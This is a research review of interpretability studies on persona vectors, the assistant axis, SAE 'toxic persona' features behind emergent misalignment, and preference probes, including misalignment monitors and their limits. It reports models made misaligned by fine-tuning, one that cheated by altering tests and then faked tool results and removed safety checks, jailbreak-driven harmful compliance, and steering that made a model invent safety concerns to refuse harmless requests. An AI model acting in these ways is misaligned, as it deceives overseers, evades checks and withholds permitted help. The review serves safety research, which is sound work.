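Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad (2026), in *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?*, tested both abilities with directions for six occupations. They extracted each direction 30 times from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Every extraction was closer to the average for its own occupation than to the average for any other, even though two of the occupations were as similar as corporate lawyer and professor of corporate law. By this standard, the directions were equally good in both models.

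Steering with persona vectors raised the share of answers that were coherent and fully in role by up to 22.8 percentage points in Qwen, but by at most 7.0 points in Llama. An ordinary prompt naming the role did at least as well as steering in Qwen and about 20 points better in Llama. Combining steering with the prompt improved single answers but did not make the role fade more slowly over 30 turns.

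Steering can have large effects on personality traits, but they depend on how the model already behaves. Feng and colleagues report these judge scores at different steering strengths:

| Trait | Strength −1 | No steering | Strength +1 | Strength +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing | 23.2 | 45.4 | 85.0 | 97.7 |
| Nervous | 6.6 | 13.0 | 45.6 | 96.8 |
| Dependable | 68.9 | 93.5 | 93.7 | 92.7 |
| Calm | 54.8 | 96.1 | 96.6 | 95.5 |
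| Self-interested | 4.8 | 7.7 | 12.6 | 20.8 |

The model was already dependable and calm, so steering could only reduce these traits. Self-interest barely increased, which Feng and colleagues attribute to safety training.

Here too, prompting is often stronger than steering. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025) found that adding a vector in a limited range of layers could match or beat the best prompt for extraversion on two of three measures, though prompts did better across traits overall. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025), directions for the Big Five, the standard dimensions of human personality, helped detect traits, but explicit instructions about personality consistently overrode steering.

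### Mapping 53 traits

*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) applied the method to 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. It classed a trait as natural if it scored at least 70 without steering and steering added no more than 10 points, and as steerable if it scored below 70 and steering added at least 10. Traits were classed as intractable if they scored low and steering hardly changed the score, or if the method could not produce usable examples for them.

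In Qwen3-8B, 28 traits were steerable, 24 were natural and one was intractable. In gpt-oss-20b, excluding the trait "evil", 18 were steerable, 29 were natural and five were intractable. All nine traits related to working as an agent, such as resourcefulness, were natural in both models. Steering produced the largest gains for exaggerated or undesirable styles, such as hyperbole and sycophancy.

Seventeen of the traits concerned how a clinician treats patients. A psychologist who had not seen the results judged seven of them desirable and ten undesirable. Six of the desirable traits were natural in both models. The seventh, an exploratory stance, was not, and the psychologist considered it desirable only in moderation. None of the undesirable traits was natural in both models. This match on 16 of 17 traits depends on one person's judgement. It is also mainly a finding about how the models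 behave without steering, which the researchers could have established by grading ordinary answers.

Zeng and colleagues tested this shortcut on the whole inventory. They predicted each trait's label from its unsteered score and whether the model refused to produce examples. These predictions matched the full procedure's labels for 92.5% of traits in Qwen3-8B and 88.5% in gpt-oss-20b. Some of this agreement is automatic, because the unsteered score helps define the labels. Still, 20 to 40 graded prompts per trait are enough to predict most of the labels without any vector.

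The team steered Qwen3-8B with every pair of 19 general traits. In 64 of the 171 pairs, both traits stayed strong, and in 67 one dominated. In the other 40, both fell more than 20 points below their best scores when steered alone. All 40 failures were among the 120 pairs of steerable traits, and none were among the 51 pairs that included a natural trait. Vectors that work separately therefore do not always produce both traits when combined, although Feng and colleagues successfully combined some, such as those for outgoing and compassionate.

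The standard method could not extract an evil vector from gpt-oss-20b, because the model refused to write the examples. Zeng and colleagues instead extracted the vector from a version someone else had fine-tuned to be less scrupulous, then added it to the original model. The evil score reached 61.6 at the best setting, though answers varied very widely. In some cases the model wrote in its reasoning that it was heading towards harmful content, and then changed course. So a failed extraction does not show that a model lacks the direction. But the study did not test random vectors of the same length, so we cannot tell how much of the effect came from this direction.

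### When the directions form

The persona selection model implies that these directions should exist before a model becomes an assistant. Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested this on OLMo-3-7B, using 17 versions saved during pre-training and four traits: evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour. Because a base model does not reliably follow instructions, they described a character called Alex and had the model continue the description.

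Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pre-training. They may exist earlier, but extracting them requires a model that can write coherent text. The evil vector reached its full effect early, while the humour vector's effect was still small at the end. The earliest vectors pointed in quite different directions from the final ones, with a cosine similarity of about 0.3 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). Vectors from early versions could still steer the finished assistant. Training on pairs of answers, one marked as better, weakened the effect of the evil and sycophantic vectors but did not remove it.

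The team found broadly similar results for Apertus-8B, another open model, except that most of its early evil vectors had almost no effect on the finished assistant. The effects can also be modest, as in one comparison on OLMo where steering raised the average evil score from 1.6 to about 14 out of 100.

This is better evidence for the persona selection model than a probe that works on both versions of a network, because steering along a direction that existed before post-training changes the finished assistant's behaviour. It does not show that the assistant uses this direction without steering, which would take an ablation to test.

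### The assistant axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for a direction that separates the Assistant from all other characters. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and averaged the activations for each role. Between 4 and 19 directions accounted for 70% of the variation among roles. The direction that accounted for the most variation ran from fantastical characters to roles like reviewer and consultant, and was very similar in the three models.

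The assistant axis is the average activation of the default Assistant minus the average for the other roles. Steering away from the Assistant made models more likely to claim a human name and life history, and strong steering could produce mystical prose. Steering towards the Assistant made them less likely to comply with harmful requests that also assigned them a role.

The researchers then simulated conversations of up to 15 turns. Models stayed near the Assistant end of the axis when they helped with code or writing, but drifted away in conversations that resembled therapy or concerned the nature of AI. They seem to move mostly in response to the user's latest message. Its text predicted where the next reply would fall on the axis (R² between 0.53 and 0.77), but hardly how far the model would move from its previous position (R² of 0.10).

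Anthropic's *assistant axis*, a summary of the research, presents the axis as a way to detect when a model begins to drift towards another character. To test whether drift predicts harm, Lu and colleagues created 2,750 opening turns in which the model played a role and answered a harmless question, then followed each with 440 harmful requests, one at a time. Openings further from the Assistant end led to more harmful answers, with a correlation of between 0.39 and 0.52, so position on the axis explains about 15 to 27% of the variation. Position doesn't capture some differences that are obvious from the prompt. For example, an angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gives more harmful answers. Because a user's words predict the position so well, a classifier that reads only the conversation might also forecast harm just as accurately.

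The axis has a stronger record as a means of control. Activation capping changes an activation only if its projection onto the axis falls below a threshold τ:

h ← h − d × min(h · d − τ, 0)

If the projection is 2 and the threshold is 5, the formula adds 3 × d, raising the projection to 5. If the projection is 6, nothing changes. At the best setting, this intervention reduced harmful answers to role-based attacks by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four tests of ability. The team chose that setting from many by comparing results on the same kinds of test, so the 60% figure may be somewhat too high.

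### Persona vectors as gateways

Beckmann and Butlin's gateway-feature hypothesis is that a persona vector, though a single direction, shapes behaviour in most or all contexts because it determines which of the network's existing computations are active. A few thousand examples of insecure code cannot plausibly teach a model what malicious advice about marriage or politics looks like. The model must already be able to produce such advice, and fine-tuning only has to activate the computations that produce it.

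Fine-tuning can shift activations along a persona vector in a simple way. In LoRA, a common fine-tuning technique, developers leave the original weights unchanged and train small additions to them. These additions can learn to add a constant vector b to every activation. If b is a multiple of the persona vector, fine-tuning and steering are the same operation. Beckmann and Butlin also point out that steering works best in a narrow band of middle layers and hardly at all in late ones, which is what we would expect if the network has to set the persona before it selects a response. This second argument is weaker, because any change made in a late layer has little remaining computation to influence.

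In their own, more direct experiment, the researchers used a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B gradually comes to claim that it is conscious. The model stores information about earlier tokens and uses it to generate new ones. Without changing the text, the researchers edited the stored information for the model's own earlier replies, moving it towards the Assistant by about 15%. When they asked "who are you?" ten times, the unedited model always called itself a ghost in the machine, while the edited model always called itself a language model. The persona seems to persist partly because the model uses its own past activations, although one conversation with one model is only preliminary evidence.

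The hypothesis is less convincing for traits in general. A gateway should work in nearly every context, but the Big Five directions depended strongly on context, and the occupational directions barely steered Llama. There may also be no single gateway, since Nadaf describes a persona subspace that contains several directions.

### Following and anticipating fine-tuning

If fine-tuning moves a model along a persona vector, developers could watch for this movement during training. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and saved a checkpoint every ten steps. They called a checkpoint dangerous if more than 6% of its graded answers were misaligned. They fitted each monitor to runs on four datasets, then tested it on 468 checkpoints from runs on three other datasets.

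A monitor based on a single evil vector missed only 3.7% of the dangerous versions, but raised false alarms for 25.5% of the safe ones. The best monitor used directions for seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking, and reduced these rates to 1.8% and 2.0%. A monitor using seven random directions missed 43.9% of the dangerous versions, so the choice of traits matters. The method of combining them also matters, since a seven-trait monitor that used simple linear regression, as the evil-vector monitor did, missed 16.6% and raised false alarms for 21.1%.

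These monitors mostly detect misalignment once it has begun. Of 24 runs that became dangerous, the best monitor flagged four before the graded answers crossed the threshold, 16 at the same time, and four later. Because it learns from graded answers, it reduces the need for grading in later runs but cannot replace grading entirely. Without recalibration, it missed every dangerous version of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model.

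Predicting a dataset's effect before training is harder. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.6-27B on wrong but harmless answers about subjects like mathematics and cooking. The more wrong the answers were, the more misaligned the model became, and the more strongly the training data projected onto vectors for dishonesty, overconfidence and machiavellianism. Taken alone, this result suggests that the vectors can predict misalignment.

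In a second experiment, the researchers generated two sets of answers for each of 12 facts, both asserting the same false version of the fact. For one set, they told the model to assert the falsehood and never admit that it was false. For the other, they described a world in which it was true. They removed these instructions before training. The second set caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts, but the two sets had similar projections onto all eight persona vectors. The projections reflected the falsehood of the data but did not predict which set would cause more misalignment.

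Filters that read only the text did no better. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, flagged at most 2.2% of any set. Among models trained on the first kind of data, however, the more strongly a probe of a model's internals indicated that it still represented the true fact, the more misaligned its answers were (a correlation of 0.96 on one set of questions and 0.77 on another). But this measurement is available only after training, when a developer can also grade the model's answers.

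### How far the judge defines the trait

In most of this research, a judge model helps create the vector and then test it. Moskvoretskii and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini both to select the answers that went into each vector and to score the answers that steering produced. If a judge confuses rudeness with malice, the mistake will affect both the vector and the test, and the results will look consistent. This error is plausible because the evil and impolite vectors changed in parallel during pre-training. Zeng and colleagues used gpt-oss-20b as the judge, so one of the two models they studied graded its own answers.

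Lu and colleagues' judge of harmful answers agreed with a person on 91.6% of 200 examples, and Moskvoretskii and colleagues compared their judge with human ratings and a second model. These checks show that different graders apply a scoring guide in similar ways, but the guide might still describe only part of the trait. When Moskvoretskii and colleagues sorted their evil answers by motive, few involved harm in the name of an ideal, partly because of the prompts they had used. A vector made from these answers might not detect a model that does harm out of conviction. Results can also depend on the test used. In *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, fine-tuned models did well on a personality questionnaire but poorly on a measure closer to behaviour.

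Villegas-Suarez and colleagues point out that persona vectors, like other probes, cannot detect a failure that nobody has thought to name. Better judging would not remove this limit.

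## Sparse-autoencoder features and emergent misalignment

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) lets researchers look for traits in a model's activations without naming them first. In June 2025, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used one to study emergent misalignment and made the first detailed link between SAE features and a broad change in a model's behaviour.

OpenAI researchers began by showing that insecure code is only one of many causes of emergent misalignment. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, along with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on wrong answers from any one field made it broadly misaligned. *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), OpenAI's shorter account of the research, describes a model trained on bad car maintenance advice. When a user asked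 how to make money quickly, the model suggested robbing a bank.

Reinforcement learning, which scores the model's answers instead of giving it answers to copy, had a similar effect on the reasoning model o3-mini. A score carries little information, so Wang and colleagues suspect that training drew on a representation of misconduct the model already had.

Their main behavioural test has 44 questions, such as what the model would do if it ruled the world. A second model grades each answer from 1 to 5, with 4 and 5 for answers that show malicious intent or promote illegal or unethical acts. The misalignment score is the percentage of answers graded 4 or 5. The researchers replaced garbled answers with new samples.

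### Model diffing

Model diffing means comparing the internals of two versions of a model to find what training changed. Wang and colleagues trained their SAE on activations from the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model as it processed pre-training text. Only 64 of the SAE's 2.1 million features are active at each token. They applied the same SAE to the finished chat model, before and after fine-tuning.

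For each feature i, they averaged its strength over all the tokens in the test conversations and calculated the change:

Δᵢ = Zᵢ(after) − Zᵢ(before)

where Zᵢ is the average strength. Suppose feature A rises from 0.2 to 1.4 and feature B from 3.0 to 3.5. Feature A ranks higher, with an increase of 1.2 against 0.5, although feature B is still the more active of the two. The researchers ranked all the features this way, using the average increase across nine models trained on insecure code or obviously wrong advice, and kept the top 1,000. A feature's number is its rank, so feature #10 had the tenth-largest increase.

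A feature's activation can rise without affecting behaviour, so the researchers tested the candidates by steering. They added each candidate's direction to the original GPT-4o's activations at a fixed strength and kept the 40 features that produced the most misaligned answers. They then tried each of these at 15 strengths, chose the highest strength that left no more than 10% of answers incoherent, and kept the ten features that produced the most misalignment. Subtracting these directions from the activations of misaligned models made the models' answers less misaligned. The researchers interpreted the ten features only after these tests, mainly by reading the texts on which each one was most active.

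The steering step greatly changed which features were selected. None of the nine features with the largest increases made the final ten, while one ranked 573rd by increase did. Ranking features by increase alone would therefore have been a poor way to find the ones that caused the behaviour.

### The toxic persona feature

Feature #10 had the strongest effect. In pre-training text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, such as a captured German pilot in the Second World War laughing about shooting at crowds. In chatbot conversations, it is most active on offensive passages and on jailbreaks (prompts designed to make a model ignore its rules), especially jailbreaks that assign the model an unscrupulous character. When prompts were paired at random, the feature's peak activation was higher on a jailbreak of this kind than on an ordinary request in 96% of pairs,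 and higher than on another type of jailbreak in 93%. Wang and colleagues named the feature "toxic persona" because it seems to represent a character rather than a single trait.

Adding the direction to GPT-4o made it answer like a comically evil villain. When granted one wish, for example, it asked for unlimited control over everyone's lives. Subtracting the direction almost completely suppressed misalignment in the model trained on insecure code, but suppressed it less in the model trained on bad legal advice. When the direction was added strongly enough to cause misalignment, answers sometimes became incoherent or broke off. OpenAI calls steering a "blunt instrument" and notes that fine-tuning can change behaviour more subtly.

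Another experiment suggests why training would strengthen this feature. Steering the original model along the feature's direction made it better at predicting the answers in every set of wrong advice and worse at predicting those in almost every set of correct advice. Training rewards better predictions, and on wrong advice it can improve them just by making the feature more active.

This also suggests a way to assess a dataset before training on it. The change in prediction error under steering distinguished wrong advice from correct advice with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.91, where 1 is perfect. Guessing would score roughly 0.67 if the calculation covered all the advice datasets, since two-thirds of them contained wrong advice. But the method predicts only whether the advice is bad, which a competent reader could often judge from the text, and not how misaligned the finished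 model will be.

Most of the other nine features relate to sarcasm or fiction, and they have different effects. Feature #10 makes a model recommend illegal acts more often but does not make it less accurate, whereas a feature for sarcasm and satire does cause factual errors. When Wang and colleagues tested their fine-tuned models on 179 prompts covering several kinds of misconduct, no model's behaviour matched the pattern produced by any single feature. However, models trained on obviously wrong advice had more activity in a feature for sarcasm in fiction and also gave more satirical or absurd answers. Feature #10 is therefore better suited to predicting whether a model has become misaligned than to predicting what it will do.

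### The early-warning results

The findings suggest that feature #10 could help forecast misalignment. The increase in its activation perfectly separated aligned from misaligned models in the set studied. Activations on a single test question were often enough to classify a model accurately, although unrelated questions worked less well.

This result is weaker than it sounds because the researchers selected the feature for rising in known misaligned models, then tested it on models fine-tuned in the same fields. They found that a single misaligned model was enough to identify the most relevant features, so the choice of feature probably does not depend on the particular nine models. But a fair estimate of the error rate would need models trained on new kinds of data, like the held-out datasets on which Nghiem and colleagues tested their persona-vector monitors.

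The classification could fail for models fine-tuned on human-written code and answers. After only 5 to 10 training steps, some of these models had moderate or high misalignment scores, but feature #10 was not very active. Some of the datasets were harmless, and the misaligned answers came with a lot of garbled text. One answer recommended urinating on a lawn every morning to keep a neighbour off it. If these answers count as misalignment, feature #10 failed to detect it. Wang and colleagues think it is probably a different phenomenon, and found that the misalignment became negligible (below 1%) when they excluded models that were too incoherent.

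The researchers mixed good and bad data, keeping the dataset at 6,000 examples and varying the share of bad ones. Misalignment appeared on the 44 questions when about 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. But feature #10 had already risen substantially at 5% bad data, when the misalignment score was still 0%.

This warning concerns the amount of bad data, not time. Each mixture produced a separate model, and the model trained on 5% bad data did not later become misaligned on this test. The feature indicated that the data contained something that would cause misalignment in larger amounts. This is useful to a developer who plans to collect more data from the same source, but it does not predict that the 5% model will misbehave.

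The reward-hacking result is closer to such a forecast. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming solutions that cheated, for example by altering the tests meant to check them. The model scored 0% on the 44 questions, but feature #10 was more active in it than in a model trained on honest solutions, though less active than in broadly misaligned models. On other evaluations, the cheating model was more likely to claim results from tools it didn't have, remove safety checks and invent facts about events after its training ended.

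Here the feature revealed something that the main behavioural test missed, but it did not identify the problem, because steering along it failed to increase false claims about tools. Additional behavioural tests revealed the misconduct. The researchers wrote these tests because they suspected that cheating might lead to subtler dishonesty, and they could have written them without looking at any activations. By repeating model diffing on the new tests, they found a separate "deception" feature, and steering along it did increase false claims about tools.

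### Would a more sensitive behavioural test have worked as well?

A score of 0% on a fixed set of questions doesn't rule out rare misbehaviour. If none of 1,000 answers is misaligned, the true rate could still be about 0.3%. The score also ignores answers graded 3 or below, whereas a feature's average strength can reflect a small shift in every answer. Part of the feature's advantage may therefore come from comparing a continuous measurement with a count of extreme cases. The average grade might also have changed earlier than the score.

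On the wider set of tests, the rate of vulnerabilities in the model's own code was the first behavioural measure to rise above its baseline as the share of insecure code in the training data grew. This is unsurprising, since the model was learning to write such code, but it would still have given a developer a reason to investigate.

Dubiński and colleagues provide stronger evidence that the standard questions can miss misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of answers to the standard questions were misaligned. But when they used a system prompt to make the model format its answers as Python strings, which resembles the training data, the rate was 22.3% with only 20% insecure code. Some misalignment appeared under this prompt even with 5% insecure code, the same share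 at which Wang and colleagues saw the feature rise.

But the tester has to know which cue to use. In another experiment, 20% of the training data consisted of recipes for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The resulting GPT-4o model gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. A tester who had not seen the recipes would be unlikely to try a prompt about fishing. Dubiński and colleagues doubt that it is practical to search through all possible cues, and think that even a much broader set of tests may miss some.

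Feature #10 rose on the standard questions without any such cue. This could help someone who has a finished model but not its training data. However, neither team ran both tests on the same models, and their training mixtures differed. Wang and colleagues diluted bad answers with good ones of the same kind, while Dubiński and colleagues diluted insecure code with unrelated conversation, which may make it easier for a model to confine its misaligned answers to code-like prompts. We don't know whether the feature would have risen in models whose misalignment depends on a cue.

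A developer who has the data can also inspect them. If 5% of a dataset's 6,000 examples are bad, a random sample of 100 would include at least one of the 300 bad examples 99.4% of the time. A reviewer would still have to recognise it, which is hard when the errors are subtle. So the feature is most likely to help when the data are unavailable or nobody can reliably judge their quality.

Feature activity might also help show whether a repair has worked. Wang and colleagues took the model trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it again on correct answers. Its misalignment score fell to 0.1% with 120 examples of secure code, and to 0.5% with 120 examples of good health advice. After the health advice, however, the activity of feature #10 remained above its original level, and the model still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. These two results may be related,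 but one comparison is not enough to establish that the remaining activity predicts the remaining bad behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues also found some misalignment after repair, using behavioural tests alone. A model repaired with 10,000 examples of helpful conversation gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 0.41% of its answers were misaligned under the Python prompt.

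### The authors' own limits

Wang and colleagues describe their study as a relatively easy case. They already knew what misbehaviour to look for, had questions that brought it out, and had a grader that could easily detect it. The fine-tuning was also short and narrow, so the relevant change was likely to be among the largest inside the model. Longer and more varied training could alter the model's representations so much that an SAE trained on the base model no longer describes them well.

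They tested how much the method depended on having the right questions by ranking features on the fine-tuning data alone. Feature #10 came 58th out of 2.1 million, and the three main sarcasm features came 45th, 47th and 73rd. Two of the ten features fell outside the top 1,000. An investigator who read descriptions of the top 100 might well have become suspicious, but would not have known which features affected behaviour, because the steering step needs a test of that behaviour. They leave open whether the method can discover a kind of misconduct that nobody expects.

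Model diffing that looks only for features that strengthen also misses those that weaken. OpenAI's follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, examined the features whose activation fell most after training on bad advice and found that strengthening some of them made misaligned models behave better. A monitor that tracked only feature #10 would not detect a model that had lost these features without becoming more like a villain.

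### Replication in four open models

GPT-4o's weights are not public, so other researchers could not check the original result directly. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the procedure on four open models with publicly available SAEs. They compared a version of each model trained on harmful advice with a version trained on good advice in the same field, rather than comparing the model before and after fine-tuning, as the original study had. Changes that come from learning about medicine or law should then mostly cancel out.

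In all four models, fine-tuning on harmful advice strengthened features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play, and weakened features for refusing requests and for the assistant's identity. Most of the features that changed had no obvious connection to alignment. From the 200 features that changed most in each of the three fields of advice, the researchers picked about 30 per model whose descriptions sounded relevant, and used them to steer the models. The table gives the highest misalignment rate that any feature produced while leaving at most 10% of answers incoherent, and the range of misalignment rates after fine-tuning on harmful advice in the three fields.

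| Model | Features tried | Features that caused misalignment | Highest rate from steering | Rates after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | 62.1% | 25.4–35.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | about 35% | 16.7–27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | 24.6% | 22.9–27.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | 16.3% | 20.7–26.7% |

The feature behind the 62% rate closely resembles the toxic persona. It activates on attempts to turn the assistant "evil" or "uncensored", and steering with it made Gemma 3 call itself a harmful assistant and propose cruel plans. Random disturbance of the network does not explain the effect. In the three smaller models, 50 random features from the same list of large changes produced average best rates of 0.06% to 0.20%, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the selected features.

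The researchers chose the steering strength to produce as much misalignment as possible, so the high rate does not show that fine-tuning works mainly through this feature. Subtracting the feature from fine-tuned models is a better test. Doing so reduced the misalignment rate from 35.0% to 5.4% in the Gemma 3 model trained on bad medical advice, but only from 25.4% to 16.3% in the legal model. Across models, the features that were best at causing misalignment were not always good at removing it.

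Vetter and colleagues also found no correlation between how much a feature rose and how strongly it steered the model. This agrees with the ranks in GPT-4o, and it is a problem for using rising features as a warning without testing what they do.

### Where the features come from

Wang and colleagues trained their SAE on a base model's activations on pre-training text. Feature #10 therefore existed before GPT-4o was trained as an assistant or fine-tuned on bad advice. This supports the persona selection model's claim that post-training reuses characters learned earlier, but it does not show what GPT-4o learned them from.

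Vetter and colleagues measured how active 23 misalignment-causing features were on each of one million web pages from an open pre-training dataset, divided equally among 24 topics. The pages with the highest average activation were mostly blogs, opinion pieces and fan pages about fictional characters. Some features, including the strongest one in Gemma 3, responded to stories about dark villains, while others responded to accounts of domination, coercion and abuse. The sarcasm features responded to mockery on almost any topic.

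This is evidence about what the features represent, but only indirect evidence about how they formed. Someone who learned about villains from films would recognise one in an unfamiliar novel, so their reaction to the novel would not show where they learned about villains. The four models' training data is also secret, and nobody knows whether it included these pages.

The researchers then fine-tuned the models on the 1,000 pages most closely associated with a feature. This made the feature more active in 21 of 23 cases, but it did not make the models coherently misaligned, and they often produced text that resembled a web page instead of an answer. Increased activity in one of these features is therefore not always a sign of coherent misalignment.

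Removing the web formatting and adding a suitable question to each page did not help much. The highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, in a model that gave incoherent answers 32% of the time. GPT-4o-mini then used the pages as inspiration for entirely new questions and answers. Training on these raised Gemma 3's misalignment rate to 10.4%, with under 10% of answers incoherent. Questions and answers inspired by random pages gave a rate of only 4.0%, so the subject matter accounted for much of the effect.

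One explanation is that the models had already learned about villains from human writing, and the new examples taught them to apply that knowledge to the assistant. This would fit Wang and colleagues' finding that human-written data barely activated the toxic persona. But unlike the pages, the new examples were written by a model and took the form of a natural exchange with an assistant, and the experiment does not separate the effects of these two differences. To show that such pages create the features, researchers would have to remove them from the pre-training data, train a model from scratch, and see whether the features still formed. Vetter and colleagues did not have the computing budget for this.

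## Preferences and emotion concepts read from activations

Persona vectors and the toxic persona feature represent how a character behaves, not what it would choose. Two equally polite assistants could prefer different things. Mazeika and colleagues found that linear probes on models' activations could predict the utilities they had fitted to the models' choices, so the activations contain some information about preferences. But the probes might have detected only properties of the options, such as their subject, that correlate with being preferred.

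Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, tried to distinguish evaluative representations from descriptive ones. They call a representation evaluative if it encodes how favourable something is to the model in its current context. For example, a network's representation of an ice cream as good is evaluative, while its representation of the ice cream as cold is only descriptive. An evaluative direction in the model's activations should predict preferences across many tasks, give a different reading when the model's evaluation changes, and change the model's choices when researchers steer along it.

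### A probe for preferences

The researchers gave Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, open models from Google and Alibaba, two tasks at a time and had them choose one to complete. The 6,000 tasks included real requests to ChatGPT, competition mathematics and harmful requests. After fitting a utility to each task, the researchers gave the model each task on its own and recorded an activation x at the end of the prompt. The probe estimates the task's utility as

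μ̂ = w · x + b

where w is a list of weights, one for each number in the activation, and b is a constant. The weights define a direction, which the paper calls the preference vector. Each activation comes from a prompt with a single task, so the probe can't compare two options. It has to estimate the utility from how the model processes that task alone.

On new tasks, the probe's estimates had a correlation of 0.87 with the measured utilities for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. When the researchers left a whole topic out of the fitting and tested the probe on it, the correlations were 0.83 and 0.87. These are predictions on held-out cases, but the behaviour predicted is still a choice between two tasks. An earlier report on the project, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, found that the probe correctly predicted Gemma's choice between two new tasks 77% of the time. The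 best possible figure was about 87%, because the fitted utilities do not match every choice.

### Why the text baseline matters

Gemma likes mathematics and fiction and avoids harmful requests, so a probe could predict its preferences well just by detecting what a task is about. A text encoder, which turns a passage into a list of numbers representing its meaning, provides plenty of information about topic. *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in LLM Embeddings* (2023) found that a single direction in such numbers could serve as a reasonable utility function for human wellbeing. That result shows that the numbers describe situations well, but it isn't evidence that the encoder wants people to be happy.

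Gilg and colleagues therefore fitted a second probe to the same utilities, using the output of Qwen3-Embedding-8B, an encoder that processes the wording of the task and plays no part in the choice. A forecaster who had only the model's past choices and the text of the new task could predict anything this probe can. The gap between the two probes therefore estimates incremental prediction, or how much the model's activations improve on such a forecast.

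The size of the gap depends heavily on the encoder. The earlier report used a small encoder with 22 million parameters, which reached a correlation of 0.35 on unseen topics, compared with 0.82 for Gemma's activations. After a reader objected that this was not a fair baseline, the author tried Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which did almost as well as the 0.63 reached by activations from Gemma's base model. This reduced the advantage of Gemma's own activations from 0.47 to roughly 0.2. In the later study, the probes on both models still beat the large encoder, and by a wider margin on unseen topics.

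Even the remaining advantage may not come from a valuation, since post-training could teach a model to gather information about a request at the end of the prompt, where the probe reads it. The same reader suggested fitting probes on one model's activations to predict another model's preferences. If each model's activations predicted its own preferences best, it would be harder to argue that the activations only describe the tasks well.

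### Preferences that change with the prompt

Another way to distinguish evaluation from description is to change what the model favours while keeping the task the same. The researchers added instructions such as "You adore cheese" or "You hate cheese". For tasks about the named subject, the change in the probe's reading correlated at about 0.95 with the change in how often the model chose them. The correlation stayed at 0.86 or higher when the task combined the subject with an unrelated kind of work, such as a mathematics problem about cheese.

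A more demanding version of the experiment changed one sentence of a ten-sentence biography so that the character either loved or disliked something. The probe ranked the matching task first out of 50 in 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma and 26 of 28 on Qwen.

The earlier report also measured how well the probe predicts a whole new set of preferences. Gemma's original utilities barely predicted its utilities under the new instructions, with a correlation of only 0.11. The probe was trained only on the original preferences, but it predicted the new utilities with a correlation of 0.63 when applied to activations recorded under the new instructions.

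### Whose preferences the probe measures

In one test, the researchers prompted Gemma to be Damien Kross, a character who enjoys cruelty and finds constructive tasks disgusting. They took 500 harmful requests and 500 harmless ones on the same topics, supplied an answer that fulfilled each request, and recorded the probe's score at the end of each answer. Harmful tasks scored an average of 4.52 points lower than harmless ones without a persona prompt, but 1.15 points higher with the Kross prompt.

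The encoder processed the same conversations, including the description of Damien Kross, an evil character. Its probe scored the harmful tasks 3.23 points lower without the persona and 1.01 points lower with it. The description shifted the encoder's scores in the same direction as Gemma's, but not enough to reverse the gap.

This reversal is good evidence that the probe detects something that depends on the character, but it did not occur in every case. In Qwen, and in both models at the end of the user's message, the gap between harmful and harmless tasks narrowed without changing sign. The encoder probe's scores for true and false statements also reversed when the prompt told the model to lie.

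The Assistant's probe also weakly predicted the evil persona's choices. Its predictions correlated at 0.24 with the persona's utilities. Those utilities correlated at −0.15 with the Assistant's, so a probe that measured only what the Assistant likes should have done worse than chance. The earlier report found a correlation of −0.16 for a very similar character, so the result seems to depend on details of how researchers fit the probe.

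The probe therefore measures the active character's preferences imperfectly, rather than one fixed set of preferences belonging to the network. The researchers fitted separate probes to six other personas and applied each probe to the rest. On average, the predictions correlated at 0.43 with the preferences of the persona being probed, but at 0.67 with those of the persona the probe was fitted to. A probe fitted to the Assistant will probably make other characters look more like the Assistant than they are, which is a serious weakness in a monitor meant to detect a change of character.

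These comparisons are also relevant to the masked shoggoth view that one agent with its own goals plays every character. If that were true, we might expect the errors of all the probes to be biased towards the same hidden preferences. Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign of this. After they accounted for the two personas involved, the predictions resembled the preferences of a mathematician persona slightly more than those of the Assistant.

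### Steering choices

To steer Gemma's choice between two tasks, the researchers added the preference vector to its activations at one task's tokens and subtracted it at the other's. Gemma chose the first task about 99% of the time, and 1% when they reversed the signs. A random vector of the same size had no effect. The researchers chose the range of steering strengths after seeing the results, but this could hardly explain such a large effect.

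Steering also worked under the other personas. It could make the evil persona choose a helpful task, which suggests that the vector does more than make the model obey its persona prompt. On open questions, steering raised a judge's rating of how evil the evil persona was from 3.1 to 4.9, but steering in the same direction left the Assistant's rating at about 1, the bottom of the scale. It still raised the Assistant's compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 65%. Steering in the opposite direction made the Assistant refuse harmless requests and invent safety concerns.

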